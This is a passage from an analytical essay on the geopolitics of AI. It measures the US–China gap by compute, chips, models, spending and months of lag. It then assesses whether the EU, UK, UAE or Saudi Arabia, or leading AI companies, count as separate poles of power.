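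Countries also do not use all their chips for frontier AI. Companies use some to choose advertisements, recommend videos and run older models, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's compute probably does not go to frontier work. A government that put a small stock of chips into one project could therefore do better than its share of the world's compute suggests.

### Where chips are and who controls them

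A chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for a customer in a third. The 72% and 10% describe where chips are, and ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. Even counting only those five companies on the American side, China is at about 7% of the American level, and the effective number falls to 1.1.

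The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. If the 5% covers only the other two-thirds, China's real share is between 7 and 8%.

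Ownership does not show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Chinese developers have rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia and may have trained models on them, but a count by owner or location would not credit those chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on such rentals.

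China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures the chips by the electricity they need, and puts China's share at about 11%. This is higher than 5% probably because China's chips do less work per watt. A reader who sees the two figures in different articles could easily conclude that China's share had doubled.

Some rankings are badly wrong because they count data centres that nobody has built yet. Voronoi (2025), a chart-publishing site, ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. But Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the whole world's capacity at 17.1 million. Voronoi seems to have included planned data centres. Epoch AI lists a proposed campus in Abu Dhabi with roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, due around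 2030, and three proposed Saudi sites that add up to about 7 million. An Emirati company would build the Abu Dhabi campus and run it with several American companies, so even when finished it would not be purely Emirati.

For the question of war, it matters who could direct the chips in a crisis. The host government could seize a data centre or cut off its power. A foreign owner might lock the host out of the software, and Washington could stop the sale of replacement chips. Nobody has tested how such a dispute would end, so a count should report chips by both location and ownership.

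### Models, papers and money

Counting models is one way to measure what developers have produced. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's list, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. China's total is 60% of America's, and South Korea's is 10%. By this measure, the effective number of poles is 2.3.

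The figures for 2024 and 2025 aren't comparable, because Epoch keeps adding older models to its list, so they don't show that China rose from 38% of the American total to 60% in a year. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, which means that in the updated data the 2024 totals must be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Segal's 40 and 15 came from an earlier, less complete list. The 2024 figure of 1.8 therefore reflects how complete Epoch's records were at the time more than the state of the race.

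The count has other weaknesses. Epoch's researchers choose the models by hand, for reasons such as historical importance or many citations. They credit a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. A small model that introduced a clever technique counts as much as the most capable system. The number of notable models is a reasonable sign of how broad a country's AI industry is, but not of whether it could build the best model.

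Spending gives a result between those for compute and models. Al Majalla reports that American companies spent an estimated $471 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, Chinese companies $119 billion and British ones $28 billion. China's total is 25% of America's and Britain's is 6%, so the effective number of powers is 1.6. These figures leave out much of China's effort because state bodies finance a large part of it. In 2026, China was reportedly preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI and data centres.

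China leads in AI research. According to Stanford HAI, it has the most AI papers, citations and granted patents, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. In Copeland's terms, this lead is potential power, which would do little to help a country in a war fought this year.

### Months behind the frontier

Another measure is how long ago the leading country had models as good as the follower's current ones. Epoch finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

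The lag depends on how researchers calculate it. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between the scores of two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines, because comparing the Chinese model with the older American one overstates the lag and comparing it with the newer one understates it.

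Estimates of the same gap between AI models can differ widely depending on how they are calculated. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months and eight index points. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months rather than four.

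Converting a lag into an effective number takes an extra assumption, because a lag in months doesn't show how strong a country is relative to the leader. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If we treat a country seven months behind as one doubling behind, it has half the leader's strength. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, was about 16 months behind at the end of 2025, judging by the 19-point gap between its Mistral Medium 3 and the top model. That is a little over two doublings, which gives France 20% of the leader's strength. The effective number is then 2.2 for the United States, China and France, and 1.8 without France. The conversion is crude, since nobody knows how military or economic value grows with capability, but it gives about two poles either way.

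The same conversion lets us compare compute with models. If American compute has grown at the world's rate, China, with 14% as much, is about 20 months behind in chips. It is about seven months behind in models. Its developers have made up much of the difference by using chips more efficiently, renting chips abroad and learning from others' published work. Some may also have used distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

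### Why ratios of index scores mean little

The table below gives the Epoch Capabilities Index scores from December 2025. It shows each model's score as a percentage of the leader's, calculated first from the raw score and then after subtracting 130 from every score.

| Model | Raw score | Raw ratio to leader | Ratio after subtracting 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.99 | 100% | 100% |
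| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) | 145.28 | 94% | 64% |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI, France) | 134.88 | 88% | 20% |
| Effective number of poles | | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Raw scores understate the gaps in strength between models. They make France look like a third pole almost equal to the others, but they also give OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, 82% of the strength of the leading model in December 2025, which no one who has used both would believe.

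The scale has no true zero. Epoch set it by giving one 2024 model a score of 130 and a 2025 model a score of 150, and could just as well have chosen 0 and 20. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10. An effective number based on those ratios is meaningless too. The differences between scores can still be used, and dividing them by 14 points a year gives a rough time lag.

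How a model's nationality is assigned can also change the count. Google DeepMind is an American-owned lab with its headquarters in London. Epoch's data to December 2025 listed it as both American and British, which would make Britain the joint leader and raise the effective number to four. Epoch's data for May 2026 listed it as American only, so Britain's top model no longer counted as British.

### Chips, electricity and armies

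China is weakest in making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which gives an effective number of 1.1. Without foreign memory chips, that figure of 4% could fall to about 1% by 2028. Epoch estimates that Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and would get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a combined lead of about 100 to one.

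Production figures list chips under the companies that design them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, so Taiwan would lead a count by factory location. A war over Taiwan could suddenly stop the American lead from growing, but this would not necessarily favour China, which Epoch estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

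Ranked by electricity generation, China would be ahead of the United States, because it generates more than twice as much. But training AI models also takes chips, which China is short of. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Chinese site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

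Military adoption would be the best measure for Copeland's purposes, since in his theory an attacker needs military strength, but it has the least data. Segal reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude in their operations in Iran, even as the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company and had declared it a supply-chain risk. He also describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the Communist Party directs private companies' technology towards the armed forces, and considers the stable relationship between Chinese companies and the state an advantage. These examples don't show how much stronger AI has made either country's armed forces. Al Majalla puts American federal AI contracts at more than $7 billion in 2026, but that figure includes civilian agencies.

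### The count

The table puts the measures together. Each percentage is relative to the leader, which is the United States in every row.

| Measure | China | Next actor listed | Effective number of poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 7% | None listed | 1.1 |
| AI chip output, Huawei against Nvidia, 2026 | Under 4% | None listed | 1.1 |
| Compute by location, 2022 to October 2026 | 14% | None listed | 1.3 |
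| Compute in large clusters, May 2025 | 20% | EU, under 7% | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Company spending on AI, 2013–24 | 25% | Britain, 6% | 1.6 |
| Notable models, 2024 (early list) | 38% | Europe, 8% | 1.8 |
| Months behind, converted to a ratio | 50% | France, 20% | 2.2 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 60% | South Korea, 10% | 2.3 |
| Raw index scores, December 2025 | 94% | France, 88% | 3.0 |

Different rows support a count of one, two or three poles. The last row can be ignored because its ratios are meaningless. The others differ because they measure different stages of AI development, from chips and spending to the finished models. China does much better on models than on chips and spending.

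China's place as the second power is more certain than any of the effective numbers. It ranks second in every row, and no third actor gets above 20% when the raw index scores are excluded. The serious dispute is whether the race has one pole or two, which depends on how much weight to give compute. Compute deserves more weight if AI progress comes to depend on running millions of copies of a model at once, for example to do research or control weapons, since a country with seven times the chips could run far more copies. If a few very good models are enough, the time lag is the better guide, and a seven-month lead does not seem long enough to put a rival out of the race.

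### Whether the gap is widening or closing

Several widely read reports in 2026 concluded that China had almost caught up. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the AI Index found the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in the autumn, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. They used the LiveBench test, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4.

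These percentages have the same defect as the index ratios. Scores also tend to bunch together near the top of a test marked out of 100, so the gap can shrink even if the leader is pulling ahead on harder work. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a broad set of tests, found a much wider gap, according to Tom's Hardware. In the autumn, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That is 72% of the leader's score, compared with 97% on the other ranking. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models, which accounts for some of the difference.

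Easy tasks also hide gaps in capability. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop (republished in El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias*, 2026). Most of them got full marks for function. The costs ranged from about $4 for a model from Alibaba to $49 for Anthropic's Fable 5, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about $12. The test is good evidence that Chinese models are cheap enough to spread quickly, as several American companies have confirmed by switching to them, but much weaker evidence about which country has the most capable model.

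The lag in months is a better measure of the trend, and it hasn't changed much. The average since 2023 is seven months, and CAISI measured eight in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch, reports a gap of six to seven months between two newer models, the Chinese GLM 5.3 and the American Claude Opus 5.5. The same article suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and American developers are making distillation harder. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. A change from seven months to nine would be well within the past range, so establishing a trend would take several more releases.

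Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fears no longer match these measurements. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. Qian blames a habit of confusing China's ambitions and resources with its achievements. If Qian is right, American leaders may perceive a decline that the data do not show, and in Copeland's theory perceived decline is what makes a state dangerous.

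The compute gap between the United States and China is widening. Epoch AI found that the five largest American owners held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the Chinese-owned share fell. Huawei's output looks set to fall further behind Nvidia's. Chinese developers have so far kept their models an average of seven months behind the frontier despite having a shrinking share of the world's chips, but it's unclear how long they can continue.

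The answer depends partly on the American government. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029.

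## Whether the EU, the UK or the Gulf states qualify

Outside the United States and China, no country or bloc exceeds about 20% of the leader's level on any sound measure of AI. But the working test for a pole is about war, and an actor with mediocre models could still change an attacker's decision if it had other strengths. The EU, the UK, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia all have something the two AI leaders want, such as machines, scientists, money or energy.

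Five criteria help to place them: whether the candidate has a developer near the frontier, controls its own compute, supplies something that other countries' AI industries need, has armed forces that could affect a war between the United States and China, and has a single authority that can decide what it does. To be a pole today, an actor must meet both of the last two, because a third power restrains an attacker only if it is able to fight and free to choose. The first three show whether an actor could rise later or slow someone else's rise.

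| Question | EU | UK | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer near the frontier | Mistral, over a year behind | Google DeepMind, but Google owns it | No | No |
| Compute under its own control | Little, with more planned | Little, with more planned | Growing, on American terms | Growing, on American terms |
| Input that others need | ASML's chip-making machines | Arm's processor designs, but a Japanese company owns most of Arm | Oil, capital and cheap power | Oil, capital and cheap power |
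| Forces that could matter | Large in total, but divided | Small, with nuclear weapons | Regional only | Regional only |
| One authority able to decide | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The European Union

If the EU were a single state, it would be a great power. Katja Bego, in a 2026 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, puts its members' combined defence spending in 2025 at about €381 billion, almost twice what they spent a decade earlier. That is roughly 40% of American spending, well inside Lind's normal range for great powers, and the EU's combined GDP is far above her economic threshold.

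But this money pays for 27 armed forces, each under its own government. Any one member can block most EU decisions on foreign and defence policy, because the treaties require unanimity. A government planning a war would have to guess what France, Germany and Poland would each do, just as planners in 1914 had to guess about each member of an alliance.

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. It had about 290 warheads in 2025, most of them for submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, and its president alone can order their use. Like Russia's weapons, they protect France far better than they would restrain a war between the United States and China. France is an American ally, so it is unlikely to rescue China. If China defeated the United States, France would have less reason to use its weapons against a government on the other side of the world.

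France is also home to Mistral AI, which was about 16 months behind the frontier at the end of 2025. Chatham House reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and gave European strategic autonomy as a reason. That is a large sum for a European AI company but small compared with American private investment in AI, which Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, puts at $285.9 billion in 2025. She also reports that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies that year and $6.21 billion in American ones.

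Public money is supposed to close some of the gap. The EU's InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, and the European Commission has planned up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip matched 2.5 H100s, as recent Nvidia chips roughly do, the five sites together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has nearly that many. Yurieva cites a projection that all data-centre investment under the EU's plans will total €176 billion by 2031, whereas the large American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone.

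Europeans will not own all of the new capacity either. Yurieva cites a very large AI campus that Microsoft and Nscale are building at Sines in Portugal. She counts both companies as non-European, but Nscale is British, so the project is better described as outside EU ownership. Analysts she cites think the first European sites of this size will probably not be EU-funded, EU-owned or built around a European frontier developer.

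Europe's armed forces also depend on American technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of the European cloud storage market, and several governments have worried that Washington could switch off military cloud services, or withhold the software and maintenance that F-35 fighters need, during a conflict. Chatham House thinks Europe might need more than a decade to replace some of these military systems. The Austrian army has moved its IT to a European supplier, and the Dutch defence ministry plans its own cloud. Until many more such projects are complete, an American president could make it hard for European forces to fight a war that Washington opposed.

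The EU's recent diplomacy shows how slowly it makes decisions. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of allies that want to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The EU's ambassadors authorised the Commission to sign only in June 2026, after settling internal disagreements with France. Yurieva sees the EU as a third player that has joined one coalition while trying to remain an independent centre of influence. That is a fair description of its diplomacy, and the EU does have real power as a regulator. But taking six months to agree to join a trade and technology coalition suggests that it could also be slow to make decisions about war.

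### The United Kingdom

The UK, unlike the EU, has a single government. It also has the best AI researchers of the four candidates, if we count researchers by where they work. But Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014, and it owns DeepMind's models and the chips that train them. In a crisis, the British government could hurt Google by restricting work at the London office. It would have much more trouble taking over that work, because it could not make Google's data centres in the United States run a British project.

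The UK government knows more about frontier models than most governments. In 2023 it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading American companies, often before their release. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that officials need a clear understanding of AI to respond to its risks and will struggle to develop it at a distance. The institute addresses that problem well, but companies give it access voluntarily, and testing a model does not give the UK the ability to build one or the right to use it in a war.

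Britain's public compute is tiny compared with that of the leading companies. Isambard-AI, the government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100, so it is roughly 0.5% the size of Colossus 2, today's largest data centre. The government has promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. That would give it about a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now, which will be a very small amount by then.

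Winter-Levy and Leicht think Britain is "bandwagoning", or allying closely with an AI power to keep access to its technology. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards. Unrelated disputes like this can threaten a country's access to AI when it relies on another country for it, and Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that a cut-off would do far more harm once businesses and government agencies had become dependent.

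The nuclear deterrent is Britain's best claim to be an independent power. Four submarines carry it, at least one is always at sea, and the prime minister alone can authorise a launch. But the missiles come from a pool shared with the United States and return to an American base for servicing. So Britain could act alone in a war this year, but it could not maintain the force for many years against American wishes.

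Britain's conventional forces are too small to change the outcome of a war between the United States and China. British defence spending is a little under a tenth of America's, which is within Lind's range for middle powers. British submarines and aircraft would be useful to the United States in a war with China, but American planners would probably not call off a war for lack of them. In the 1960s Harold Wilson's government showed that Britain could make its own decision by refusing to send troops to Vietnam, but the refusal did not stop the United States from fighting.

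### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf monarchies have money, cheap energy and governments that can act quickly. Electricity supply is a serious bottleneck in the United States, where projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the UAE can build faster because state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

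The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The other four gigawatts are still only planned. The partners expect to switch on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE this year, and that part was almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

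The UAE has an advantage in energy, but it does not have 5 gigawatts to spare for the whole campus. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the whole campus would use a quarter as much as the entire country. The UAE is building a solar and battery project that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Together they would meet about two-fifths of the campus's demand.

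The war with Iran has also shown how exposed these sites are. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later the Iranian armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map next to an air base that American aircraft use. Reuters then reported that the UAE was redesigning the Stargate campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences around them. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, points out that Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Splitting up the campus would also make it less suitable for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. This exposure to Iranian attack leaves the UAE poorly placed to threaten a great power.

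The UAE's supply of chips depends on Washington. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its export rules for the country, citing Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Emirati forces had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iranian targets and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

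Under the new US rule, most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips, except government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also exempt, but only for 270 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they move their headquarters to the United States or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners. That would probably secure its chips, but it would give the UAE less control over its leading AI company.

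The exemption for government agencies matters more to whether the UAE counts as a pole, because it lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips directly. If they bought many, the UAE would have compute that no American company owned. But Washington could still change the rule or stop the sale of replacements.

The Saudi government launched Humain, its national AI company, in May 2025. Aramco, the state oil company, has bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, keeps the other 51%. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports further financing from Infra, a state infrastructure fund. Humain aims to have 1.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

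Humain's chip orders are so far much smaller than its targets. In October 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, which would fill about 5% of the capacity it wants in 2027. Humain has set aside 50 of those megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its first large foreign tenant, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement, with capacity due from late 2027. Humain plans to sign up customers and then borrow against their contracts. This is sensible finance, but it means that foreigners will use much of the compute in Saudi Arabia.

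Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has a developer near the frontier. Saudi Arabia's Humain has an Arabic-language model, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's oil company, uses a specialised 70-billion-parameter model to help run its oilfields. But UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC signed a partnership with G42 and OpenAI for AI agents to coordinate its production and sales.

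Emirati pilots have shown that the UAE will fight, but neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons or could send a large force to the Pacific. Oil is probably their strongest source of leverage in a war between the United States and China, since China imports a lot of it from the Gulf. But an embargo would take months to hurt, and both monarchies rely on American protection, so they could not easily use oil to restrain the United States.

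### Why a chokepoint does not make a pole

A chokepoint is a stage of production that others depend on and cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. Winter-Levy and Leicht consider ASML's position unusually strong because chip factories need its machines and expertise continuously. A country that sells valuable training data, by contrast, may lose its leverage after one sale.

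These countries can affect how fast the United States and China grow stronger. If the Dutch stopped supplying a country, its chip factories would get no new machines and would slowly lose the use of their old ones. In the earlier calculation, this would change w, the chance of surviving by waiting, for the states concerned. It would barely change q, the chance that the winner of a war is safe afterwards, because the Dutch could not attack the winner. It would also have little effect on a short war, because armies would fight with chips they already had.

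Chokepoint states are not entirely free to use their leverage either. The United States has led restrictions on ASML's exports since 2019, so it has a large say in whom the company can sell to. ASML also makes the light sources for its machines in California. The Dutch government probably could not use ASML as leverage against the United States without losing parts and protection that it needs. Taiwan is even more dependent, since its defence plans assume American help.

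The great powers have chokepoints too. Nvidia relies on China for critical minerals, as CFR notes, and the US and Chinese governments both use export controls to get concessions. Using these controls also gives a rival a reason to find substitutes. China has a state-funded project to copy ASML's machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had made significant technical progress. Even with working machines in a laboratory, China would still be far from having a factory that makes millions of good chips, but a chokepoint gives less leverage once the target has started to prepare for losing access.

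### A multipolar market or a lasting divide

Chatham House's paper argues that the AI race may become multipolar, for four reasons. Governments are spending much more on defence, and some of what they buy will help civilian AI companies grow. Technology companies are working more closely with their own governments, which may help small countries concentrate limited resources. Countries that fear dependence are turning to domestic or trusted suppliers. And if investors lose faith in American companies' huge spending, attention may move from the most capable models to cheap ones that are good enough.

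On this argument, AI competition consists of three races: to build the best models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. Chatham House thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Ukraine provides some evidence for this. Its companies have developed drones and AI systems that, according to several reports, routinely outperform Western ones, and Gulf states and the US military have asked Ukrainian experts for help against Iranian drones. A less dramatic example is Eutelsat, a European satellite operator. Governments and companies have bought more from it, although its American rival Starlink has a much more developed network.

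Winter-Levy and Leicht expect most countries to fall further behind. They argue that compute, better models, more users and more revenue reinforce one another in the United States and China, widening the two countries' lead. Other countries use frontier AI through a live connection to foreign data centres that Washington or Beijing could cut off. Domestic data centres help only partly, because the models need updates and the chips need replacing. Winter-Levy and Leicht list France, India and the UK among the countries stuck in this position.

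The evidence on access supports Winter-Levy and Leicht. A British technology deal was held up by a dispute about food, and G42's chip exemption has an expiry date. Their claim that the United States and China have 90% of the world's compute is less certain. It matches the 2025 estimate for large clusters, but Epoch AI's newer figures by location add up to about 82%. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, almost twice the share in the essay, though every other country is still far behind.

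Two of the essay's arguments are too strong. The first is that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities. This is true of models available only through an American company's website, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The second is that a shortage of compute means falling behind, which China's developers have shown is not always true. The essay does allow that some countries may follow close behind the leaders, and says the value of second-best models will depend on whether small gaps prove decisive. China also has far more engineers and money than France or Britain, so other countries may not be able to repeat what it did.

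Chatham House's case is weak in a different way, because it is about markets. It counts the AI industry as "multipolar" if more countries have successful companies and no one or two actors dominate the supply chain. The paper explicitly leaves out AI's usefulness on the battlefield and the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and calls its conclusions speculative. It also reports that, by some estimates, venture investment in European dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses) grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, but that American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European members of NATO combined.

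Both predictions could therefore come true. Many countries might have useful AI industries and good drones while only two could build the best models or fight a war across the Pacific. Winter-Levy and Leicht's argument is better for counting poles because they look at what other states could do if a great power refused to help them. Their argument would be stronger if AI systems began to do most of the work of improving AI. Segal thinks middle powers might then never catch up.

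Chatham House's argument would matter more if cheap, widely available AI turned out to decide battles. Ukraine has held off a much larger army partly because it adopted new technology quickly. A middle power that became very hard to conquer would be safer, but it would not automatically be a pole, because it might still be unable to rescue one superpower from the other.

### What each candidate would have to achieve

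China is a useful benchmark because it is the weaker of the two existing poles. It has about 10% of the world's compute, its models are about seven months behind, and its government and armed forces do not need American permission to act.

Of the three, the EU has the most of what a power needs. On paper its members already spend enough on defence, and the largest obstacle is political. They would need a common authority that could commit forces within days, and other governments would have to believe that it would do so. France would also have to credibly extend its nuclear protection to its partners. The authority wouldn't need all 27 members, and a core group around France and Germany might be enough.

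The EU would also need several times more compute than it has planned. Five gigafactories with 1.25 million H100-equivalents would have about 7% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. But the world total has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for two years before the sites opened, their share would be less than 1%, or a little more if they used better chips. Mistral or another European developer would then have to use that compute to more than halve its 16-month lag. A slump in American AI spending would make both tasks easier.

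To qualify, the UK would need a frontier developer and compute that it controlled, and armed forces several times larger than it has. A country of its size is very unlikely to be able to pay for all of that alone. Its best chance would be to join a European group. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which together have about 500 warheads, although each government kept the right to decide for itself.

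The Gulf states are furthest from qualifying. They would need chips that did not depend on American approval, data centres that could survive a regional war, and an AI developer of their own. They would also need armed forces that could threaten a great power, which in practice probably means nuclear weapons. Acquiring those would take years, and other states might attack to prevent it.

Middle powers could also combine. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two leaders, pooling sovereignty with similar countries, and hedging between suppliers. Only pooling could plausibly produce a third AI power. A programme that combined European money and ASML's machines with Japanese industry, South Korean memory chips and British researchers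 would have most of what it needed.

Such a programme would probably take a long time. Airbus, a European joint venture, began in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. The partners would have to agree on where to put the chips, who could use the models, and what would happen if one of them quarrelled with Washington. Unless they also made decisions about war jointly, an attacker would not have to treat them as one actor. A shared laboratory without a shared defence policy would add to the members' potential power but would not make them a pole.

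During 2026 two of the four candidates moved closer to Washington, as the EU joined Pax Silica and the UAE traded military support for chips. American pressure could reverse this. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology. Chatham House argues that such coercion speeds up attempts at independence, citing China, where American export controls gave the government another reason to build a domestic chip industry. Even with that motive and far more money than any middle power could spend, China's chip makers are still far behind Nvidia.

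## Whether leading AI companies count as powers of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have better AI models than any middle power, and Google also owns far more chips than any middle power. If power depended only on building good models, these companies would rank well above Britain, France and the Gulf states. Some commentators think they are already powers in their own right.

### The case for counting companies

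The best-known argument that technology companies count as powers of their own comes from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021), published when his essay "The Technopolar Moment" appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, described the world as "Not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar, technopolar." He argued that large technology companies have a form of sovereignty over digital space because they own it and write its rules.

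Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government told them to. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* adds that Microsoft, rather than any government agency, first discovered and cut off the Russian hackers who had broken into US agencies the year before.

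Segal calls the leading AI laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", partly because of the money behind them. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Including defence research would narrow the gap. Segal also thinks the laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, and that a company could cut a weaker state off from its models or compute in a dispute over tax or regulation.

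The case for counting companies as powers looks even stronger when measured by compute. Each of the largest American owners has more AI compute than all Chinese companies together. The effective number of poles was 1.1 with the five American companies counted as one country, but it would be about 5.6 if each were a separate power with an equal share. The count by compute therefore depends heavily on whether these companies act independently of Washington and of one another.

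### Why Bremmer moved back towards states

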